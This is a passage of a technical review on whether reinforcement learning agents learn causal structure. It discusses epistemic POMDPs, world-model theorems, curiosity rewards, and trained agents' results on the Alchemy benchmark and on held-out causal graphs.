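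As a result, the agent stops experimenting too early. Suppose the left switch works the kitchen lamp in only one of the four training wirings. The agent presses it, sees the kitchen lamp come on and assumes it knows the whole wiring. In a held-out house where the left switch also works the kitchen lamp but the other two switches are swapped, it will be wrong about both.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that this sort of uncertainty arises even when nothing in the environment is hidden. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right place. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. If it then misreads more than 5% of the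 maps in new zoos, it would have done better to peek. Although each map fully specifies where the otters are, a robot with limited training can't be sure how to read it.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't see the whole state. Here the hidden part is which environment the agent is in, out of all those consistent with its training experience. In this model, each test episode starts with a random draw of one of these environments, weighted by probability, and the agent isn't told which was drawn. If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's average reward in the model equals its expected reward at test.

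In one of their examples, an agent must keep guessing a picture's label until it gets it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose training leaves it 90% confident in "shirt" and 10% in "coat". Standard training produces a policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture, so in the one case in ten where the label is "coat", it repeats "shirt" until the episode is cut off. An agent with memory tries "shirt" and then "coat", and makes 0.1 wrong guesses on average. For an agent without memory, the best policy is to guess at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its confidences. Here that means guessing "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, which averages 0.6 wrong guesses.

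They prove the general result that the best policy at test usually needs memory, and that the best policy without memory usually needs randomness. The best policy may even choose actions that would be wrong in every environment the agent considers possible. For example, pressing a second switch to check the wiring is unnecessary for an agent that already knows the wiring, whatever it is.

Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea by training four policies on overlapping samples drawn from 200 Procgen levels, penalising them for disagreeing and combining them into one. On new levels, the combined policy did clearly better than an ordinarily trained policy in three of four games and about as well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the Maze game, the ordinary agent's test score fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it had started from.

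In an environment with resampled rules, the agent is therefore uncertain about both θ and p(θ). It can learn about θ by experimenting during the episode, but it learns little about p(θ) from a single episode. This is why its performance on held-out causal graphs depends so much on how many different graphs it met in training.

### Constant mechanisms and constant generators

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction, a method for finding the causes of a variable from data collected under different conditions. For example, several families might live in identically wired houses but use the switches differently. One family always presses the left and middle switches together, so both predict the kitchen lamp equally well. In another family's house, only the left switch predicts it. The method looks for sets of variables that predict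 the lamp in the same way in every house, and keeps the variables that appear in all such sets. With high probability these are direct causes of the lamp's state, provided that no family has tampered with the lamp itself.

Amy Zhang and colleagues brought the approach to reinforcement learning in 2020. They studied block MDPs, in which environments look different but share the same underlying states and rules. An agent can then ignore everything that does not causally affect reward, such as the image background, and expect the rest to work the same way in a new environment.

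This approach assumes that the mechanism stays constant while other things vary, but in Alchemy the mechanism itself varies and only its generator is constant. In data pooled from many episodes with full, unrotated cubes, a red potion would leave a given stone unchanged half of the time and turn it into each of its three neighbours one time in six. These averages are correct and stable, but they don't help the player decide what to do with a red potion in a particular episode. The useful constant is a relation between mechanisms, namely that green reverses whatever red does. A learner that discards everything that differs between episodes would lose the current mechanism, which is what the player has to find out.

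The two cases have the same form once θ is included. The probability of the next state given the current state, the action and θ is the same in every episode. But θ is hidden, so the agent has to infer it again in each episode before it can use this relation.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Several theorems go in the opposite direction, from an agent's success to its knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent decides optimally under a large enough set of alterations to its environment, an observer can reconstruct the causal graph from the agent's decisions alone, along with the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's reward.

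A small example shows how the reconstruction works. An agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a lamp is lit. It sees neither the lamp nor the switch, but it knows that someone has forced the switch on with probability q and otherwise forced the lamp off. The bulb lights 80% of the time when the switch is on, so the lamp is lit with probability 0.8q. As q rises, an optimal agent changes its guess from "off" to "lit" when 0.8q passes one half, at q = 0.625. An observer who knows nothing about the bulb can work out how often it lights from the value of q at which the guess changes, since 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

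The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Regret is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. With a regret of up to 0.1 points, the agent may change its guess anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, so the observer's estimate for the bulb lies between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regrets the error grows in proportion to the regret, although the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

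Their proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which excludes any task in which the agent moves or transforms things. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops this assumption and applies the result to POMDPs.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their agent receives goals made up of sequences of subgoals, and a goal's depth n is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another with an error of at most

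√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To get the estimate, the observer offers the agent a choice of bets. For example, the agent may aim for the lamp to light at most k times in 100 presses, or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these. With the faulty bulb, as k increases, a good agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is near 80. For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.19 at depth 11 and at most 0.06 at depth 101.

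The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only the immediate effects of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. They also argue that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, if two variables change together at each step, an agent needs only their joint probabilities to pursue goals, but to cope when someone interferes with one of them, it must also know which influences the other.

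### Whether a good score is enough

A high score in Alchemy does not meet the conditions of these theorems, so they do not prove that a high-scoring agent has a causal model.

The score is an average, whereas the theorems require competence in every case. An agent that matched the ideal observer in 95% of episodes and scored nothing in the rest would still average about 270 points. Richens and colleagues found some evidence, though not a guarantee, that averages may be good enough in practice. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

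The range of changes is also too narrow. Richens and Everitt require competence under every local intervention on every variable, but Alchemy's generator makes only the changes its constraints allow. The red and green potions have opposite effects in every episode, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what the agent would do if they didn't.

It is less of a problem that the agent isn't told the chemistry. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent knows which alteration has occurred, but they note that an agent that manages without this information also meets the condition. The agent loses some reward while finding out the chemistry. In Alchemy this loss can be very small, since the ideal observer scores only about 4 points less than the oracle.

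The theorem about goals fits Alchemy even less well. It requires many goals, and Alchemy has one. It also requires that every state can be reached from every other, but potions run out and stones never come back from the cauldron. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and allows the agent to act at random, provided δ is below one half. But the theorem still doesn't apply if the chemistry is added to the hidden state, because no action leads from one chemistry to another.

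Cifuentes also notes that the extended theorem, oddly, applies even to an agent that can't see anything, because its goals are defined by hidden states and have no time limit. Wandering at random then achieves these goals as well as any other policy, and only the agent's first choice reveals what it knows. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world at all.

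A tester could get closer to the theorem's conditions by letting an agent explore a chemistry, then taking away the cauldron, supplying unlimited potions and asking for the eight possible stones in long, varied sequences. Success would be much stronger evidence that the agent's policy contained a model of that chemistry. As Richens and colleagues stress, it still wouldn't show that the agent used the model to plan.

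### The value of an experiment

Another approach is to judge an agent by the experiments it chooses. The usual measure is information gain, the amount by which an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about θ. For an experiment with outcome s, it equals

H(s | h) − H(s | h, θ),

where H is entropy, the average unpredictability in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is to the agent, and the second how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the rules. Alchemy's rules are deterministic, so the second term is zero there. The information gain of the first red potion on a full, unrotated cube is therefore the whole entropy of its outcome, 1.79 bits.

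Suppose a faulty stone turns into any of the eight stones at random, whatever the potion. The outcome has an entropy of 3 bits whether or not the agent knows the rules, so testing the stone gives no information about the rules. An agent rewarded for surprise would still prefer this test to testing the red potion. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching static because it can never predict the next image.

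Information gain is the right measure of an experiment's value only if the aim is to learn the rules, and is a rough substitute if the aim is to score points. For example, an agent that tests an unknown potion on a worthless stone at the very end of an Alchemy episode may learn a lot, but the test can't earn it any points.

Calculating information gain normally requires an explicit belief state, which is impractical in rich environments. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) ask whether the predictions of an in-context learner could replace that belief state. An in-context learner is a sequence model that predicts better as its input grows, without any change to its weights. They assume its predictions are exactly Bayesian.

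Their main negative result concerns environments with noisy rules in which each state depends on the one before. They prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions has an average equal to the information gain in all such environments. They do this by constructing two environments in which the reward has the same average but the information gain differs.

The best candidate they found is a masking reward, which measures how much worse the model would predict the rest of the episode without one of its observations. Part of the reward reflects information about the rules, but part comes from the way one state leads to the next. Seeing a stone turn blue helps the model predict what the stone will look like after the next potion, even if the agent learned nothing about the rules from the change.

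That second part disappears when outcomes depend only on the chosen experiment and θ, not on the current state. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the masking reward then approaches the information gain from below as episodes get longer. A second reward, learning progress, measures how much better the model would predict the same outcome if the agent repeated the experiment. On average, it is at least as large as the information gain. The difference vanishes as evidence accumulates, but by then little is left to learn.

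They tested these rewards in three environments, including a modified Alchemy. At each of five steps, the agent could pick any of 108 stones and any of six potions and see the result, so its options never depended on what it had made before. In a noisy variant, one type of stone per episode gave random results. The researchers then measured how well a model could predict ten other transitions from the evidence the agent had collected.

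Without noise, agents trained on surprise and agents trained on the masking reward both did well, followed by those trained on learning progress. With one faulty stone type, the agent trained on surprise collected less useful evidence than one choosing experiments at random, while the agent trained on the masking reward did best. Agents trained on surprise failed in the same way in a noisy version of the code-breaking game Mastermind and in a task where agents had to map an unknown function from noisy measurements.

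The free choice of stones makes this problem easier than the original Alchemy, where an agent has only the stones on the table and each potion changes the stone available for the next test. The positive results for the masking reward therefore don't carry over to the original game. Surprise at a potion's effect is still a sound guide in that game, because the effects are deterministic. Neither result would cover a version with both persistent stones and noisy potions.

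## Trained agents tested on Alchemy

The first agents trained on Alchemy did about as well as the random heuristic, which keeps no record of what any potion did. Wang and colleagues tested two agents when they released the game in 2021. IMPALA averaged 140.2 points per episode and V-MPO averaged 156.2, against 145.7 for the random heuristic and 284.4 for the ideal observer. By the end of 2022, other researchers had trained agents that scored above 250 on the symbolic version. They changed several things at once, so it isn't obvious which ability the first agents had lacked.

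### The first scores

The two agents are named after their training algorithms, IMPALA and V-MPO. The IMPALA agent used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The V-MPO agent used a six-layer transformer, which can look back over its earlier inputs and pick out the relevant ones. In principle, either agent could carry what it learned about a potion from one trial to the next. Both trained for 20 billion steps and then played 1,000 test episodes with frozen weights.

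In the 3D version, neither agent could score above zero without help. The researchers first trained other agents on a single fixed chemistry, with extra rewards for using potions, and then had the new agents imitate them early in training. This could have taught the new agents to use potions indiscriminately. However, another V-MPO agent, trained on the symbolic version without imitation, scored 155.4, practically the same as in the 3D version. Since the symbolic version has no images or movement, this result also shows that they were not the main obstacle.

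These scores are easier to compare as a share of the distance between the random heuristic and the ideal observer:

share = (score − 145.7) / (284.4 − 145.7).

V-MPO covered 8% of this distance in 3D and 7% in the symbolic version, while IMPALA's share was −4%. V-MPO beat the random heuristic by about 10 points. This lead is more than four standard errors, so it is probably real, but it needn't reflect much knowledge of chemistries. The random heuristic often dips a stone into a potion of a colour that has just failed to change it, and an agent can avoid this by remembering a single step.

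### How V-MPO played

Wang and colleagues checked whether V-MPO was learning during the episode, first by counting the potions it used. The ideal observer uses fewer in the tenth trial than in the first, because by then it knows the chemistry and no longer needs to experiment. V-MPO used more potions than the ideal observer in the first trial and didn't cut down later. An agent whose potion use stays level either knew the chemistry from the start or learned nothing useful during the episode, and V-MPO scored far too low to have known the chemistry.

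To check whether V-MPO's experiments were informative, the researchers used the ideal observer's reasoning to work out how many chemistries were still possible given what the agent had done and seen. V-MPO's actions narrowed down the chemistry effectively. This makes sense because the agent uses so many potions, and each one is an experiment whether or not the agent chose it as one. V-MPO therefore had the evidence for a much higher score but didn't use it.

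The last diagnosis tested whether an agent's moves reflected the fixed pairs of opposite potions. The researchers wrote two artificial players that keep a belief state and look one move ahead. For each possible move, they add up the values of the stones they expect to have afterwards, then choose a move at random, favouring those with higher totals. The players differ only in whether they use the pairs. If a red potion has just turned a round stone pointy, the player that uses the pairs expects green to turn pointy stones round, whereas the other only rules out green having the same effect as red. Both players assign a probability to every possible move, so the researchers could calculate which player made an agent's actual moves more probable. The ideal observer's moves fitted the player that uses the pairs, and V-MPO's fitted the one that doesn't.

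The random heuristic's moves also fitted the player that doesn't know the pairs, although the heuristic has no beliefs. V-MPO's result therefore shows only that the pairs made no visible difference to its choices, not that it was learning potion effects one colour at a time.

### Aids that raised the score

Wang and colleagues gave the V-MPO agent extra help to find out what it lacked.

The most informative aid was a complete description of the current chemistry, added to the agent's input at every step. With it, V-MPO scored close to the ideal observer in the symbolic version. The agent could evidently plan a sequence of potions and use facts about a chemistry to choose among 40 actions, so its problem had to be in obtaining those facts.

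V-MPO was also given a less informative aid, the ideal observer's belief state, as a list of the chemistries still consistent with the results so far. This list rules out very little at the start of an episode, so the agent has to experiment to narrow it. V-MPO scored somewhat lower than with the true chemistry, but much higher than without help. It used fewer potions in the last trial than in the first, and its moves now fitted the player that knows the pairs. It could therefore learn when to experiment and when to stop, as long as another program worked out which chemistries were still possible.

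This places the failure in the step from potion results to knowledge of the chemistry, but doesn't identify its cause. The belief state acts as a perfect memory of the episode, and the program that calculates it also uses all of Alchemy's regularities. It would therefore help either an agent that forgot its results or one that remembered them but didn't know that each potion acts along parallel edges.

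The same two aids raised scores less in the 3D version, possibly because the agent needs a long series of movements to use a single potion, or because it couldn't match the facts about the chemistry to the objects on the screen. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave the agent the symbolic observations as well as the images. The symbolic observations made no difference on their own, but together with the chemistry or the belief state they raised scores to about the level of the symbolic version. The agent still had to move around and pick things up as before, so the movements can't have been the main difficulty.

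The remaining aids gave the agent no extra information during the test. They were auxiliary tasks, extra predictions that the network was trained to make while also learning from reward. In the counting task, it predicted how many stones had each visible feature and how many potions had each colour. In the other, it predicted the current chemistry.

With the counting task, V-MPO came close to the ideal observer in the symbolic version, and both its potion use and its remaining uncertainty fell over the episode. This was the only condition in which any of the 2021 agents learned well during the test without privileged information. Predicting the chemistry helped less, and training was slower and varied more between runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this prediction may be about as hard as playing the game well. In 3D, counting also raised scores considerably, but the best results still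 required the chemistry or the belief state as input.

Counting helps in the symbolic version even though the agent's input already includes the colour of every potion, so the counts add no information, and they are unrelated to the potions' effects. To count red potions, the network has to treat a red potion in position 2 and one in position 9 as the same kind of thing. It needs to do the same to use what it learned about red potions in one trial when a red potion is in a different position in the next.

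### Choosing potions by colour

AlKhamissi and colleagues built this equivalence into the interface. In the original symbolic version, an action refers to a position, as in "put stone 1 into potion 2". Potion 2 may be pink in one trial and orange in the next, so the same action can have different effects within an episode. In the altered version, the agent chooses a stone and a colour, and the software picks one of the remaining potions of that colour, which reduces the number of actions from 40 to 22. They also replaced the list of twelve potions in the input with six numbers, one for how many potions of each colour are left. V-MPO had to predict these same counts in the counting task.

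Their agent was much smaller than the V-MPO agent. It combined an LSTM with an episodic memory, a list of past events that the network reads through a single transformer block. Each entry records the potion's colour, the reward, and the stone's features before and after. All their experiments ran on one graphics processor, whereas each V-MPO experiment on the symbolic version took 460 core-hours on specialised chips and 1.4 million core-hours on ordinary processors. The small agent averaged 272.85 points, 92% of the way from the random heuristic's score to the ideal observer's.

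To find out which change mattered, AlKhamissi and colleagues restored the original formats step by step and retrained the agent each time. They also tested each trained agent with nothing written to its episodic memory, and the last column shows those results.

| Input | Actions | Memory entries | Mean score | Share of distance | Score with memory empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour counts | By colour | Altered | 272.85 | 92% | 168.88 |
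| Original | By colour | Altered | 243.83 | 71% | 171.59 |
| Original | By position | Altered | 156.34 | 8% | 156.70 |
| Original | By position | Original | 158.91 | 10% | 153.40 |

Restoring the original input lowered the small agent's score by 29 points. Restoring the original actions as well lowered it by another 87, to within a point of the symbolic V-MPO agent's score. When their memory was empty, the agents that chose by colour lost between 72 and 104 points, so much of their success came from results they had recorded earlier in the episode. The agents that chose by position lost almost nothing. In the third row, the memory still listed what each colour had done to each stone, but the agent had not learned to use it.

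AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that an agent choosing by position needs a better architecture to infer which colour each action refers to. Their table doesn't show whether choosing by colour is enough on its own, because they never combined it with the original memory entries.

### Penalties and other departures

The agent that scored 272.85 was also trained with penalties. It lost 0.2 points for using a potion that had no effect, and 1 point for choosing a colour that had run out, choosing a stone already in the cauldron, or using the same colour twice in a row on the same stone. When AlKhamissi and colleagues trained an agent without the penalties, it scored 236.06, or 65% of the distance. The penalties therefore account for 37 points of the first agent's 127-point lead over the random heuristic.

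The penalty for repeating a colour also provides information about the rules, because a second potion of the same colour never changes a stone. Without this penalty, an agent has to learn the rule by wasting potions.

AlKhamissi and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that exploration is a bottleneck. This doesn't contradict the finding that V-MPO's actions revealed the chemistry. V-MPO explored enough within each episode to gather plenty of evidence, but an agent may still explore too little during training to get varied experience of acting on such evidence and being rewarded for it. Curiosity rewards like those Elmoznino and colleagues tested on a modified Alchemy encourage informative experiments, but they don't by themselves teach an agent to use the results.

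Two other departures matter less. The researchers cut each trial from 20 steps to 15, the fewest that let an agent use everything on the table. If anything, this made the test slightly harder, because an agent that wasted a step might not have time to finish. They also changed how heavily the agent discounted future rewards. V-MPO multiplied a reward's value by 0.99 for each step of delay, while the small agent began training with a factor of 0.7. At 0.7, a reward ten steps away is worth less than 3% of an immediate one, so the agent has almost no incentive to experiment for the benefit of later trials. The researchers raised the factor to 0.95 once the agent stopped improving.

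### Was it the structure or the interface?

Wang and colleagues say V-MPO failed to identify the structure of the task, noting that it failed even in the symbolic version and did well once it had the chemistry as input. AlKhamissi and colleagues blame the interface instead, since the same agent scored 244 when it chose potions by colour and 156 when it chose them by position.

The interface can't be the whole explanation, because V-MPO chose by position in every condition yet came close to the ideal observer when it had the chemistry as input, and again when it trained on the counting task. Choosing by position makes the game harder to learn from reward alone, but not impossible. V-MPO must also have been capable of learning the structure, since the counting task taught it nothing about causes and effects and still made most of the difference. Most likely, V-MPO never learned to treat potions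 of the same colour as equivalent, so it couldn't begin to work out the rest of the chemistry. The 2021 scores are therefore good evidence that these agents didn't infer the chemistry, but weak evidence that agents of this kind can't. An obvious check would be to test V-MPO with actions chosen by colour, but neither paper reports this.

The altered interface also builds in some of Alchemy's structure. One of Alchemy's five regularities is that potions of the same colour have the same effects. An agent that chooses by colour doesn't have to learn this, because it cannot treat two red potions differently. The altered memory entries also record exactly what an agent needs to look up each colour's effect on each stone. An agent could do fairly well with this lookup table alone, knowing nothing about cubes, parallel edges or opposite pairs. Neither paper gives a score for such an agent, so it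 is hard to say how much of the 127-point lead required the other regularities.

AlKhamissi and colleagues counted how often their best agent used a potion it should have known would have no effect. For example, an agent that has seen orange make a small stone large should know that yellow, its opposite, won't change a small stone, even if it has never tried yellow. The ideal observer never makes such mistakes. The trained agent made far fewer than the random heuristic, but it still made many that knowledge of opposite pairs or parallel edges would have prevented. An agent can evidently get 92% of the way to the ideal observer's score with only a partial grasp of the rules.

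In the agent's transformer block, 15.6% of the units were active in one direction for a potion colour and in the other for its opposite, so the network represented the pairs in some form. Many LSTM units tracked whether a stone's value was positive or negative. But no single unit responded to a particular corner of the cube, except through the value of the stone there. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the agent had reduced the cube to a square with one corner for each of the four values. Such an agent would struggle when missing edges force it to lower a stone's value before raising it.

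The scores fit this idea only loosely. In episodes with a full cube, the agent averaged 309.90 and the ideal observer 313.31. If a quarter of the test episodes had full cubes, as the generator's probabilities imply, the averages in the remaining episodes are about 260 for the agent and 275 for the ideal observer. Missing edges widened the gap from about 3 points to about 14. But the random heuristic would average about 137 in those episodes, so the agent covered roughly 90% of the distance between the heuristic's average and the ideal observer's. It must have handled most missing edges well enough, or met few stones that needed a long detour.

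### Planning with a learned model

Pinon and colleagues separated learning the rules from choosing actions. They had a random player play a million episodes of the symbolic version and trained a transformer to predict the results of the player's actions. The transformer never learned to choose actions. During the test, a search program used its predictions to explore possible sequences of moves and pick a promising one. With the least planning, the combination averaged 79.3 points, far below the random heuristic. The score rose with more planning and reached 251.5, which is 76% of the distance to the ideal observer.

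This shows that random play contains enough information for a network to learn a great deal about how chemistries work, which agrees with the finding that V-MPO's nearly random play revealed the chemistry. But the networks had to learn different things from that play. A network that predicts potion effects has its predictions corrected after every potion. An agent that learns from reward gets points only when it drops a stone into the cauldron, perhaps several potions later, and has to work out which of its choices earned them.

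The result doesn't settle the dispute about the interface, because adding a search program changes much more than the format of the actions. The model learned from far fewer episodes than V-MPO, but this isn't a straightforward gain in efficiency, because the search has to run the model many times before each move, whereas V-MPO runs its network once.

### How often the agents had met each chemistry

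Alchemy has 167,424 chemistries, but agents train for so long that they encounter nearly all of them many times.

Wang and colleagues report that agents trained in the symbolic version for 20 billion steps, or a billion episodes. These figures don't agree, because a symbolic episode lasts 200 steps, so 20 billion steps make only 100 million episodes. They do make a billion 20-step trials, which may be where the second figure came from. On average, agents would have visited each chemistry about 600 times by the step count, or about 6,000 times if they trained for a billion episodes. The 3D agents trained for 4.44 million episodes, or about 27 visits per chemistry.

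The number of visits per chemistry varies widely around the average, because the generator strongly favours full cubes. The table gives the expected number for each chemistry, assuming that training used the full generator.

| Preconditions | Number of chemistries | Pinon's model, 1 million episodes | 3D agents, 4.44 million episodes | Symbolic V-MPO, 100 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full cube) | 1,536 | 163 | 723 | 16,276 |
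| 1 | 18,432 | 14 | 60 | 1,356 |
| 2 or 3 | 147,456 | 3 | 15 | 339 |
| All | 167,424 | 6 | 27 | 597 |

If training left out rotated cubes, as the standard test episodes do, the remaining chemistries came up four times as often. Even with rotation, the chance that the 3D agents missed a single chemistry is about 4%. AlKhamissi and colleagues correctly describe the 1,000 test episodes as held-out, but nothing prevented the same chemistries from appearing in training.

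An agent still can't succeed by memorising moves, because trials start in too many different ways and it isn't told which chemistry it is in. But it could succeed by storing all 167,424 chemistries and ruling them out one by one, much as the ideal observer does. A high score on the standard test therefore shows that an agent can quickly identify which of many familiar chemistries it is in, but not that it could cope with an unfamiliar one.

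Low scores are more informative. The symbolic V-MPO agent had trained on even the rarest chemistries hundreds of times, so it can't have failed because the test chemistries were new to it. For Pinon's model, a million episodes from the full generator would leave out around 5,000 chemistries and include most of the others only a few times. With so little repetition, memorising chemistries one by one would be much harder, so the model probably learned at least some of the regularities they share.

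One later method explicitly relies on a list. Jacobson, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Task Adaptation in Meta Reinforcement Learning via Latent Hypothesis-Planned Exploration*, trained a separate predictive model for each training task in a simplified text version of Alchemy. In a new task, their agent performs the actions about which the stored models disagree most, then adopts the model whose predictions came closest. In one example, a red potion is the best first move in both of two possible chemistries, so using it wouldn't show which chemistry applies. A blue potion makes gold in one and iron in the other, so the agent tries blue first. The agent found the closest stored model in 65–75% of trials, compared with 18–28% for random exploration, and solved the game up to four times as often. It experiments skilfully, but it needs no general knowledge of how chemistries work. The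 method would also be impractical in the full game, because covering every chemistry would take 167,424 models.

The direct way to rule out memorisation is to keep some chemistries out of training. Saha and colleagues trained a small transformer on full-cube chemistries and held out a tenth of them. The network was given transitions showing what two of the three potion pairs did to every stone, and had to predict what a potion from the third pair would do to a given stone, rather than play the game. When training succeeded, it answered essentially every question correctly, including those about held-out chemistries. It relied heavily on how stone values are arranged on the cube, which is the same in every chemistry. When the researchers hid all the stone values during testing, accuracy fell below 10%.

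A network can thus learn regularities that carry over to new chemistries, at least when it doesn't have to gather its own evidence. These questions were easier than the ones a player faces, because no edges were missing and the potion always changed the stone. The held-out chemistries were also new only as combinations of a stone map and a potion map. For each one, about nine tenths of the chemistries with the same stone map were in the training set, and every chemistry obeyed the same constraints.

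## Trained agents tested on unfamiliar causal graphs

An agent in an unfamiliar house has to gather evidence by pressing the switches itself, which Saha and colleagues' network didn't have to do. In two studies, DeepMind researchers and their collaborators kept some causal graphs out of training and then let agents experiment on them. Both studies used abstract variables, each a node of the causal graph, instead of stones and potions.

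### A quiz on five variables

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues gave an agent a new causal graph in every episode. Each graph has five nodes, and every arrow has a weight of +1 or −1. A node's value is the weighted sum of the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it), plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A node without parents therefore stays close to zero. The environment always hides one of these parentless nodes from the agent.

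An episode lasts five steps. The first four make up the information phase, which earns no reward. In each, the agent picks a visible node, the environment sets it to 5, and the agent sees the values of the others. The last step is the quiz. The environment sets one of the visible nodes to −5 and shows the agent which one, and the agent then chooses a node and receives that node's value as its reward.

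Suppose that setting node 2 to 5 sent node 3 to 5 and node 4 to −5. If the quiz sets node 2 to −5, nodes 3 and 4 should swap values, so the agent should choose node 4. An agent that picked the node with the highest value so far would choose node 3 and lose 5 points.

Choosing a node at random scores −1.25 on average, because the announced node is at −5 and the other three average zero. An agent can raise its average to zero just by avoiding the announced node. Two simpler learners scored close to these figures. The one that ignored its observations averaged −1.25, and the one that couldn't remember earlier steps averaged 0.08. An agent therefore needs the results of the information phase to score well above zero.

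Each of the ten possible arrows can be positive, negative or absent, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. Dasgupta and colleagues held out 408 of these, consisting of twelve picked at random and every graph that differs from one of those twelve only in its node labels. They trained the agent, a recurrent network, on the rest with reinforcement learning. They then froze its weights and tested it on each held-out graph with each of the four possible quiz questions, for a total of 1,632 episodes. They repeated this with eight copies of each agent.

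### Seeing a value and setting it

The researchers trained separate agents with different kinds of evidence in the information phase. In the observational condition, agents couldn't set the value of any node. The best of these agents could pick a node and see a sample from the undisturbed graph in which that node happened to have the value 5.

Reading a value of 5 on a node differs from setting the node to 5. Suppose the only arrow runs from node 2 to node 3, with a weight of +1. In the undisturbed graph, a reading of 5 on node 3 suggests that node 2 is about 2.5 on average, since node 2 and the noise in node 3 are equally likely sources of the excess. If someone forces node 3 to 5, node 2 stays near zero. A player who treats the forced value in the quiz as an ordinary reading will overestimate node 2, and in a more complicated graph can lose points for this mistake.

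Dasgupta and colleagues wrote a program that treats the value set in the quiz as one it happened to observe, but otherwise reasons perfectly from the probability of every combination of values in the current graph. The agent scored higher than this program (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵), but only when the announced node had parents. Those are the cases in which observing a value and setting it lead to different predictions.

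In the interventional condition, the agent could actually set the nodes. Over all test episodes, it did only slightly better than the best observational agent, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). It did clearly better when the hidden node influenced both the announced node and another visible one (p = 10⁻⁵). A hidden common cause can make two nodes vary together even if neither affects the other, and in general only an intervention can distinguish this from a real effect.

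In the counterfactual condition, the quiz reused the random noise from the last step of the information phase, so the agent had to work out what the values would have been on that step if a different node had been set. For example, if two nodes both have an expected value of 5 but one was slightly above 5 on that step, it will be slightly above 5 again in the quiz. The agent in this condition beat the interventional agent (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), but only in episodes where several nodes tied for the highest expected value. It learned to remember the noise even though the noise is so small that this can have been worth only around a tenth of a point in those episodes.

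Agents that chose their own observations or interventions also beat agents that had to choose at random. Dasgupta and colleagues take this as evidence of good experimental design, but random choice is a weak baseline. Four random picks from four nodes cover fewer than three different nodes on average, so an agent could gain a large advantage by trying each node once in a fixed order, without using one result to choose the next experiment.

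The agents ranked in the same order on six-node graphs, of which there are about 14 million. Interventions also remained more useful than observations when the researchers replaced the simple sums with curved relationships.

### How unfamiliar the held-out graphs were

The held-out graphs were less than 1% of the total, and many training graphs differed from them by a single arrow. To rule out cycles, the generator lets arrows run only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered nodes, in training and held-out graphs alike. Over thousands of episodes, an agent can learn that setting the value of node 4 never affects node 2, so when those two nodes vary together, it doesn't have to work out which one influences the other.

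The program that reasons from probabilities alone doesn't use this rule. Some of the agent's advantage may therefore come from having learned the order of the nodes rather than a general method of telling causes from correlations. This is still the kind of learning that resampled graphs should produce, since the agent applies a constant rule to a new graph. But Dasgupta and colleagues didn't test graphs with arrows in the opposite direction, so we don't know how the agent would perform without the rule.

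### Learning to experiment by imitation

Dasgupta's agents practised experimenting millions of times. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment just from recordings of an expert. Their agent only predicted the expert's next action during training, and first acted for itself in the test.

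The main environment has five variables, A to E, all visible. Each episode has a new causal graph with new weights and noise levels, and the order of the variables is random. The agent first has five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and see what happens. It then receives a goal variable, whose value it has to make as high as possible. The expert, a hand-written program, tries all five variables in turn, starting with a random one, and then takes the best action for the goal.

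Lampinen and colleagues argue that an imitator can in principle learn to experiment on a new causal graph and act on the results. The experiments follow a fixed routine, which is easy to copy. Once the agent has completed the routine, it has all the information it needs to act well, and its training data contains many examples of an expert acting on such information. They stress that these recordings aren't purely observational data, because they show interventions and their results. The imitator can learn from those results without having run the experiments, as a person can by reading about an experiment.

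In every training graph, D had no influence on E, either directly or through other variables. In the held-out test graphs, the strongest influences on E ran through D, so the agent had to discover that D affects E and use this when its goal was to raise E. Its network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, with nothing built in to make it treat D like the others. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward.

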